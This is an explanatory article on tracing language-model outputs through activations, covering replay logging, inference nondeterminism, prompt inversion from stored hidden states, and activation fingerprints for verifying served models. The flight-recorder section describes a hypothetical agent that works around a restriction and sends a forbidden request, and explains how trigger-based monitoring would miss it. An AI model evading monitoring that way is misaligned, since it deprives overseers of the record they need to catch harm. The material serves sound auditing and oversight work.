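# Activation fingerprints and causal traces for explaining individual outputs of language models

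## What it means to trace an output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, which the serving software normally discards after producing the token. Tracing an output means recovering those numbers for one run and working out which of them led the model to that text. Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A smaller number come from inference verification, which checks whether a company that sells access to a model really runs the model it advertises.

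### One token through a transformer

Suppose a user enters "The Colosseum is in". Software first splits the text into tokens, and a single word can take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". An embedding table then converts each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

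The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of such layers, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

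leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at every position it can draw from. The head scores how well each key matches the query, scales the scores, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. These weights set how much of each value the head adds to the residual stream. A causal mask restricts the head to the current position and earlier ones, so the state at "in" can contain information from "Colosseum", but not the reverse.

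The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a longer vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons.

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP components. This makes tracing tractable, because a researcher can split the final vector into each component's contribution. The split alone does not give a causal account, because each contribution depends on earlier ones.

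At the end, an unembedding matrix maps the vector at the last position to one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gumbel-max trick, which most serving software then uses to pick a token. The software uses a seed to generate one random number $g_i$ per token and outputs the token with the largest $z_i + T g_i$, where $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness counts. If "Rome" has a logit of 5.0 and "Italy" 3.5, with no other token in contention, the probability of "Italy" at temperature 1 is about 18 per cent. The software still outputs "Italy" if the random numbers are 0.2 for "Rome" and 2.1 for "Italy", because the totals are then 5.2 and 5.6.

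The internal states explain why "Italy" had an 18 per cent chance of being sampled, but not why it was sampled on this occasion, which depended on the random seed. At temperature zero, there is no random term, and the model always outputs the token with the highest logit.

The software then appends the sampled token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 predictions, each of which depends on all the tokens sampled before it. Because of the causal mask, adding a token doesn't change the states at earlier positions, apart from small numerical noise.

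### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model component computes at one layer and one token position. The residual stream after layer 20 at the token "Colosseum" is an activation, and so is the output of an MLP at that position. To explain an output, researchers need to say what these vectors represent, and the single neuron is the obvious unit to start from.

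Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, and changing these neurons' values alters the model's behaviour on all of those things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model encodes more properties than its vectors have dimensions. For example, three directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane cannot each have their own axis, so a reading along any axis mixes at least two of them. With thousands of dimensions, a network can fit in far more directions that are almost perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as an unproven hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each property to have its own.

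Individual neurons are unreliable units of analysis, so researchers have turned to features, which are directions or other units in the activations that respond to a describable property of the text, such as "this is a landmark" or "the sentence is in Italian". Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour associated with the property. This requirement matters for tracing because a direction can correlate with a property even when the model does not use that direction.

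The move away from neurons is not a settled success either. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding where a model stores a given variable. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active units. Their features did no better than the plain entries of the activation vectors. The best results came from a method that specified the variable first and then searched for directions that represent it.

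A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together perform a computation. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability, using a dataset of prompts that exercise it. Others look for the circuit that produced the answer to a single query, often represented as an attribution graph. Explaining an individual output calls for the single-query kind, because a circuit that holds on average over a dataset may not describe what happened in an unusual case.

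### Log, fingerprint, reading, trace

An investigation of the Colosseum answer could yield four different things. The simplest is a log: the prompt, the reply, the name of the model, perhaps the seed. A log can be complete and still not match any computation that the named model would perform. The provider may have run a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits, or its software may have had a bug. Ordinary logs would have looked normal in two cases that Karvonen and colleagues mention. In one, an Anthropic fault kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. In the other, tests of companies serving the model Kimi K2 found that some vendors reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of tool use.

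An activation fingerprint closes part of this gap. It is a short summary of the model's activations, a few numbers per token, that the provider stores with the reply. A checker later recomputes the activations from the logged text and compares them with the fingerprint. A match means that the text and the internal states belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could write "Rome" by hand, run it through the model, fingerprint the result and get a perfect score. The fingerprint also doesn't show what the internal states were about.

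A reading is a description, in words or labels, of what a state represents. Lincroft and colleagues give an example made with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to an intermediate layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the token "Tower". This shows that the information was present at layer 20, but not that later layers used it. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 20, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the lens's top-ranked tokens.

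A causal trace is the reconstructed chain from the input through internal states to one output, with evidence that each link had an effect. Lincroft and colleagues found evidence for one link using activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. They copied the "Tower" state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A single patch is far from a full chain, but unlike a log, fingerprint or reading, it supports the claim that this state was enough to change the answer in this context.

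"Fingerprint" and "activation" have other meanings in the literature. *TokenPrint* (2026) projects hidden states into lists of tokens and uses the lists as a fingerprint of a model's provenance. The fingerprint in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) involves no internal states; it consists of the answers that a served model gives when asked many times for, say, a random number from 1 to 100. In *DNF* (2026), a fingerprint is a secret trigger that an owner plants in a model to prove ownership later, and "activation" means that the trigger fires. These fingerprints all identify a model, while the kind that Karvonen and colleagues study ties a particular piece of text to a particular computation.

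"Causal tracing" also began as the name of one patching method. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. They then restored single states from the clean run to see which ones brought back the right answer. Other writers extended the name to patching from a clean run into any corrupted one, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against using the name at all. A causal trace in the broader sense may use this method, among others, to gather evidence about a link.

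### Why this token and not that one

"Why did the model write this?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't say what the model might have written instead. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Standard methods for scoring the influence of input words tend to single out the last one, "from". That is true but uninformative, because "from" only rules out ungrammatical continuations. The influential word is "dog" if the question is why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" if the alternative is "walking".

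Yin and Neubig call the token produced the target, $y_t$, and the alternative the foil, $y_f$. One of their measures deletes input token $i$ and compares the two effects:

$$S(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a token, $x$ the full input and $x_{\neg i}$ the input without token $i$. A word that raises the output for the target and the foil equally scores zero. They tested these scores on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, the contrastive scores agreed with the grammar better than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The test measures agreement with what a linguist would expect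 the model to use, but the model might use something else.

The contrast can also be in the input. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and patch in activations from other prompts. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark and recalls its city. Patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", locates the part that determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. All three results are correct explanations of why the model answers "Rome", but none of them covers what the two prompts being compared have in common. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal a component that only represents that the answer should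 be a country.

The metric used to score the output narrows the question further. If the metric is the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", a component that raises both equally has no effect on it, even though that component may be the reason the model names a city at all. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the comparison input and the metric define the task.

How much the answer varies with the comparison input is an empirical question. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a search for the circuit that detects repeated segments in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, using four ways of constructing that input. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. Rewording a contrast may therefore do little harm, but all four comparisons isolated the same ability. The three Colosseum prompts each vary a different property, so a trace based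 on each one answers a different question.

Philosophers and psychologists had reached much the same view of explanation in general. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises a theory that sorts contrasts into three kinds, which are within one object, between two objects, and between one object at two times. Someone investigating a model's output may want to explain any of these: why the model produced one word and not another, why it responded differently to two nearly identical prompts, or why it behaves differently today than it did last week.

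A complete question also specifies a level of detail. Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at a position, the output of one MLP or attention head, a single neuron or feature, or only the path between two components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and then moving to finer ones. "The state at the landmark's name carried the city" and "this head copied the city to the last position" could both be true of the same run, and the choice between them as an explanation depends on who needs it.

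### Why the model's own account is not a trace

Asking the model to explain its output takes much less work than tracing it, but the reply is another output, sampled token by token through the same process, and needs explaining as much as the first. Attention gives later tokens access to information from earlier states, so a self-report could in principle draw on those states, though nothing in the forward pass guarantees that it will. Barez and colleagues describe a strong form of this idea, the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that under the right prompting a model can report internal variables that outside observation of its behaviour would not reliably reveal.

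A model's explanation of how it did a sum may not describe the computation it ran. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. If a user asks such a model how it added two numbers, it may well describe carrying the one, because that is how people write about addition. It would give the same explanation whichever algorithm had run.

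Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a somewhat different case because the later computation can use it, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. The text also has internal causes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) copied activations between runs on two versions of a prompt and measured how far the output distribution moved towards that of the other version. Copying activations for two selected groups of tokens closed 16.2 per cent of the gap in one model and 19.3 per cent in another, while using the same number of randomly chosen tokens consistently closed less. The selected tokens account for only part of the gap at best, but the result supports the view that internal states help shape the wording of the reasoning.

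Models may get better at describing themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training data made from pairs of prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". The researchers patched activations between the two prompts at many layers and positions and recorded whether the answer changed. The patching result counts as the correct explanation, so anyone who doubts a particular self-report has to run the experiment.

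## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

The operator of a model can save the activations behind a reply as the model computes them, or save everything needed to replay the run and recompute them later. Recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals, but a replay gives access to every component of the model, including those whose activations nobody thought to save. In practice, the choice usually depends on storage.

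### The storage sum

Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 values. In a 16-bit format each value takes two bytes, so for one token the residual stream after every layer comes to

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 262 MB for 1,000 tokens. Saving the output of every attention layer as well doubles the figure. The MLP outputs then take no extra space, because subtraction recovers them apart from rounding.

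A sparse record keeps only the active features. If each layer has 50 of them, and each takes four bytes for its ID number and two for its strength, the record takes 9.6 kB per token, about 1/27 the size of the full record. But features reproduce an activation only approximately, so a record of features alone permanently loses the remainder. It also limits later investigation to the set of features the operator used.

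The smallest record holds only the tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabulary size of Llama-3.1-8B as 128,255 tokens, so a four-byte integer is more than enough to identify any of them.

| Record | Per token | Per 1,000 tokens | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after every layer | 262 kB | 262 MB | 262 TB |
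| 50 active features per layer | 9.6 kB | 9.6 MB | 9.6 TB |
| Token numbers only | 4 bytes | 4 kB | 4 GB |

Replaying a token-only record requires the model's weights, which take about 16 GB, as much as the residual stream for some 61,000 tokens. However, one copy of the weights serves every run. Replay also needs little computation, because the model can process existing text in parallel (prefill) instead of generating it one token at a time (decode). Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe prefill as typically one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than decode.

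Keeping the tokens and the weights is therefore the sensible default. Saving activations makes sense if the operator expects to lose access to the weights or the hardware, or if an investigation will need the exact numbers.

### What the record must contain

COAI, in *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, lists a checksum of the model, the tokenizer version, the random seed and a hash of the input as the ingredients for recomputing all activations. A checksum or hash is a short string calculated from a file or text, and it almost certainly changes if the content does. It can confirm that a text is the original one, but nobody can run a model on it, so the record has to hold the tokens themselves. A fuller list looks like this:

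- The weights, with their checksum. The model's public name is not enough, because a provider can change the weights behind it. The provider also has to keep the weights of retired models for as long as anyone may want a replay.
- The tokenizer and the exact token numbers of everything the model received, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the markers that separate speakers, and the results of tool calls. A web page that an agent read in March may have different content in April. Token numbers are safer than text because the same string can split into tokens in more than one way, and a model doesn't always generate the split that the tokenizer would choose.
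- The output tokens, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, point out that a server may move a request to a different slot in a batch partway through, so the random numbers have to belong to the request rather than the slot.
- The numerical precision of the weights and of the arithmetic.
- The versions of the software and hardware, including the number of GPUs and the way the model is divided among them.

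The last item covers many components. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the deep-learning framework, Nvidia's CUDA and cuDNN libraries, the compiler, the GPU's microarchitecture, its driver and the connections between GPUs among the things that determine the result of training a model. All of these can also affect the arithmetic in a replay. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), existing methods for repeatable output work only within one GPU architecture. The paper introduces ReproFuse, a system that is meant to give identical bits across architectures by restricting all arithmetic to a single standardised operation.

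### Different replies at temperature zero

The same prompt can give different replies even at temperature zero, where sampling has no random term. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

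The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits.

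According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which GPU thread finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, for example, gives identical bits every time. The lab therefore rejects a common explanation for why the order of operations varies between two runs of the same prompt, which is that a GPU combines the results of parallel threads in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of that explanation.

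The batch does vary. A server processes many users' requests together, and the kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU) divide the work according to the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests in the batch, each processor handles whole requests and computes the sum as $((a+b)+c)+d$. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, though not on what the other users wrote.

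A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when batch size is fixed. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one prompt with no other requests in the batch. On an Nvidia H100, they still got more than one reply until they switched off the default attention kernel. At token 280, a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which are adjacent values in BF16, and this was enough to swap the top two tokens.

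Small differences can also grow through routing in mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of these models have several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different. Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, so other users' tokens can keep a token from reaching its expert. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture-of-experts model, but all 1,000 replies were identical when the researchers used kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. Routing may therefore have amplified the differences in that test, but it did not start them.

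One changed token can alter every token after it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then ran them again under normal load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and hardly any tokens matched after it. Such changes can also affect an agent's actions. Among 188 queries from a function-calling benchmark, Qi and colleagues found two in which the model called a function differently when the batch shape changed.

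Yuan and colleagues measured how test scores varied across twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In FP32, a 32-bit format, it was zero. They therefore propose storing weights in 16 bits but doing the arithmetic in 32. This makes rounding errors much smaller but does not fix the order of additions, and the same model's score still varied slightly on another benchmark.

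### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, now offer modes that use such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version.

Deterministic kernels are slower because they cannot always divide the work in the fastest way. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one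 of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415.

Several newer systems keep most of the fast kernels and control the shape of the batch instead. They rely on a weaker property that most of those kernels already have: a request gets the same result in any slot as long as the batch's shape stays the same.

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens the fast way and then checks them in windows of fixed size, so that the check always does its additions in the same order. If the check gives a different token, the server rolls back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no rollback, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

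CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt by itself and then pads the batch to a fixed size for decoding. With 32 requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The drawback is that each prompt has to wait until the ones before it have been processed.

BlockLock lets prompts share a batch. In its main mode, it gives each prompt a row of fixed width, so the lengths of the other prompts no longer change the batch's shape. Qi and colleagues measured 0.5 to 0.8 per cent more latency than with ordinary PyTorch batching. Their guarantee covers only runs with the same batch size and row width, so the operator has to record both.

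Testing on one model can give false confidence in any of these methods. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a whole serving system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state always produce bit-identical logits at each output position. They tested vLLM's deterministic mode with two attention kernels and SGLang's with two. Three of the four combinations passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed in every category on Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google. The categories were batch size, splitting a long prompt into chunks, the difference between prefill and decode, and reuse of earlier computation.

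Their own system, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that such scheduling choices don't change the logits, although the proof assumes the GPU compiler is correct. Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

### Replaying the tokens instead of the conversation

An investigator can replay a run without generating the reply again, by running the recorded prompt and reply through the model together in a single prefill pass. The text cannot diverge, because each position receives the recorded token regardless of what the model would have chosen this time. The causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier states.

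The activations still differ slightly, because prefill and decode use different kernels or divide the sums differently. Qin and colleagues tested nearly this case. They generated a reply on one server, gave a second server the prompt plus longer and longer parts of the reply, and compared the logits at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 53 of 384 pairs matched bit for bit on standard vLLM, while all 384 matched in batch-invariant mode. For Gemma3-4B, 5 or 192 pairs matched in batch-invariant mode, depending on the attention kernel.

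The test counts a difference in the last bit as a mismatch, so these figures don't show that a replay is misleading. Such small errors will rarely matter to someone who wants to know whether a state contained the name of a city. An activation fingerprint from the original run can show whether the differences are of the expected size.

Near-ties are harder. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs on the same question reached the same point in the text. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91. The other gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. If the second run is the one on record and the replay produces the first run's probabilities, the recorded word, "have", comes second. A trace could explain why both words were strong candidates and why "need", at about 3 per cent, was not, but it could not explain why "have" won, because that depended on rounding in the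 original run.

A sampled reply has the same problem when two tokens' totals, including the random term, are almost equal. In both cases, only a replay with the original kernels and batch shape can be expected to reproduce the choice. The operator can make near-ties easy to spot by saving the scores of the top five tokens at each step, which takes about 30 bytes per generated token.

### A flight recorder with four levels

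COAI proposes varying how much detail is recorded during a run. At level 0, the recorder stores a run number, a hash of the input, the model version and the results of any automatic checks. At level 1 it stores feature activations or a summary of them for each layer, and at level 2 it stores statistics of the residual stream, such as the mean and variance. At level 3 it stores all the activations. The recorder would normally stay at a low level. If a checker detected suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to access sensitive data, the recorder would switch to level 3 for a set number of steps. COAI presents this as a first idea and does not report building it.

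The weak point is the trigger, which has to start full capture early enough to record the important computation. Suppose that an agent settles on a way around a restriction at step 40 and sends the forbidden request at step 60. A checker that inspects requests will start full capture at step 60, after the computation of most interest. If the request looks ordinary, full capture never starts, and people may discover the harm only weeks later.

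Aircraft recorders avoid this problem by recording continuously and overwriting the oldest data. An operator could do the same with activations. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the residual stream for the latest 10,000 tokens of each of 100 agents would take about 262 GB of memory, and older activations would still be lost.

A complete record of tokens is a better safeguard, since an investigator can replay step 40 whether or not anyone noticed it at the time. The trigger can then be limited to marking runs that deserve a closer look and saving the original activations when a replay might not be exact.

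### Recovering the prompt from stored activations

The work of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that storing activations is no safer than storing a user's words. They prove that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last position. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model consists of very smooth (real-analytic) operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. The researchers construct weights for which the two states differ, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

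The SIPIT algorithm recovers the text from the stored states. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps it and repeats the search at the next position. The number of trials is at most the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, and in practice far smaller, because gradients guide the search. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on average and trying only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary.

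The SIPIT attack needs the model's weights and the states at every position for at least one layer, and a full activation record contains those states. The state at the last position is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Adding noise to the states does not reliably prevent the attack, which still succeeds if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

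*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) qualifies the claim that language models are invertible. Several operations in a transformer map different inputs to the same output, so the claim holds only for a restricted set of inputs. That set includes users' prompts, so the qualification does not protect them.

Records of single components may reveal less. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string. They trained a second network to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation as a given one. After an attention head had copied the count to the last position, strings with the same count but a different letter produced nearly the same activation. But they ignored differences of up to 10 per cent, and SIPIT can exploit much smaller ones. An operator who saves only a few component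 outputs and rounds them heavily probably exposes less of the prompt, but neither study measured how much less.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored hidden states should carry the same data-protection obligations as the prompts. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument was about traces of training data in the weights and doesn't cover the states that a model computes from a user's message. If they are right, an operator asked to delete a prompt would also have to delete its stored hidden states.

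A token-only record exposes the prompt even more directly, so the operator needs to encrypt both kinds of record, restrict access to them and limit how long it keeps them. COAI also suggests redaction, but this conflicts with replay. Replacing a patient's name with a placeholder changes the state at that position and can change every later state, so the investigator would be tracing a different computation.

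## Fingerprinting activations to check which computation ran

A replay gives an investigator a full set of activations, but these are only useful if they match what the model computed when it produced the reply. They will rarely match exactly, because batching, kernels and hardware all affect rounding. The investigator needs a test that tolerates rounding differences but fails if the server ran a different model, a compressed version of the right model, or the right model on a different prompt.

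Karvonen and colleagues treat checking which computation ran as a hypothesis test. A provider claims to have used specified weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. A verifier runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and scores how much the two runs differ. The null hypothesis is that harmless numerical noise explains the whole difference, and the verifier rejects it if the score is above a threshold. The provider and the verifier can be the same company, since an operator also needs to find faults in its own servers.

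### Activation-DiFR step by step

DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". The version that uses activations works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, with $k$ rows and $D$ columns. $D$ is the length of the activation vector, and $k$ is much smaller, for example 8. The rows are perpendicular to each other and have length one.
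2. While generating the reply, the provider takes the activation $a$ at a token position, computes the fingerprint $f = Pa$, and stores these $k$ numbers with the reply. It can then discard $a$.
3. The verifier later runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy in one prefill pass, which gives a recomputed activation $\hat a$, and computes $\hat f = P\hat a$.
4. The verifier computes the distance $d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and averages it over several tokens.
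5. It compares the average with a threshold set on honest runs.

The method works because random projections roughly preserve distances. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, if $n$ points are projected at random into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ and rescaled, all the distances between them will very probably be preserved to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. This number does not depend on $D$, so a model with longer activation vectors doesn't need longer fingerprints. With $k = 8$ the guarantee is loose, and a single distance is typically off by about a quarter. That is accurate enough to tell a faulty run from an honest one if the faulty run is several times farther from the reference.

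Here is an example with invented numbers, in which $D = 4$ and $k = 2$:

$$P = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the verifier's replay gives $\hat a = (3, -1, 2, 0)$, so the fingerprint is $\hat f = (2, 3)$. An honest provider computed $(3.02, -1.00, 1.98, 0.02)$ and stored the fingerprint $(2.01, 2.99)$, which is 0.014 from $\hat f$. A provider using 4-bit weights computed $(2.8, -0.9, 2.3, 0.2)$ and stored $(2.2, 2.9)$, which is 0.22 from $\hat f$. If earlier honest runs never produced a distance above 0.03, the verifier could set the threshold at 0.05, which accepts the first provider and rejects the second.

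Multiplying 0.22 by $\sqrt{4/2}$ to allow for the lost dimensions gives 0.32, while the true distance between the full vectors is 0.42. A fault that raised the first value and lowered the third by the same amount would not change the fingerprint. Any projection to fewer dimensions misses changes in some directions, but a fault that wasn't designed around a random matrix is very unlikely to lie entirely within those directions.

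Karvonen and colleagues count one byte for each number in the fingerprint, so $k = 8$ takes 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full activation of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. Storing a fingerprint only every few tokens saves more space.

### Two other checks

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest values of an activation instead of a random projection. Small values are more vulnerable to rounding because they often result from two large numbers cancelling. In 2,000 replays of Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values in the final hidden state kept the same exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The worst errors were mostly in the smaller half of the values.

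TOPLOC stores the top 128 values once every 32 tokens. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per pair, so TOPLOC encodes the pairs as a polynomial. For example, if position 3 has value 7 and position 10 has value 21, the line $y = 2x + 1$ passes through both points, and the coefficients 2 and 1 replace four numbers. In the same way, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients, which take two bytes each. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic to avoid rounding, and storing the modulus brings the total to 258 bytes. The verifier finds the largest values in its own replay, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values.

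The replay fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits (the mantissas) differ too much on average. Honest runs with different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with a different model had at least 125. When a run's prompt included an instruction to always praise tacos and the verifier's prompt didn't, at least 67 exponents differed.

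Ong and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after analysing error statistics from the same experiments, so accuracy may be lower on new hardware. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference.

Token-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, needs no stored activations. The verifier uses the provider's seed to regenerate the random numbers and adds them to its own logits. A token's score is the highest of these totals minus the total for the token the provider reported. In the earlier Colosseum example, the totals were 5.6 for "Italy" and 5.2 for "Rome", so reporting "Italy" would score 0 and reporting "Rome" would score 0.4. On Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than two in 1,000 tokens from an honest provider had a gap that large.

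A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many. A faulty model often picks the same token as the correct one, and a matching token adds nothing to the score. Even with 4-bit weights, 92 or 93 per cent of tokens matched. Activations differ at every position, so the verifier can use them to detect the same fault much sooner.

### How well the checks work

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each configuration, they generated up to 512 tokens on each of 2,000 prompts. The reference configuration ran vLLM on one H200 GPU in BF16 at temperature 1. The legitimate variants used older A100 GPUs, divided the model among four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. Each faulty configuration changed one setting: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens),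 a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues trained the detectors on half of the tokens and tested them on the other half.

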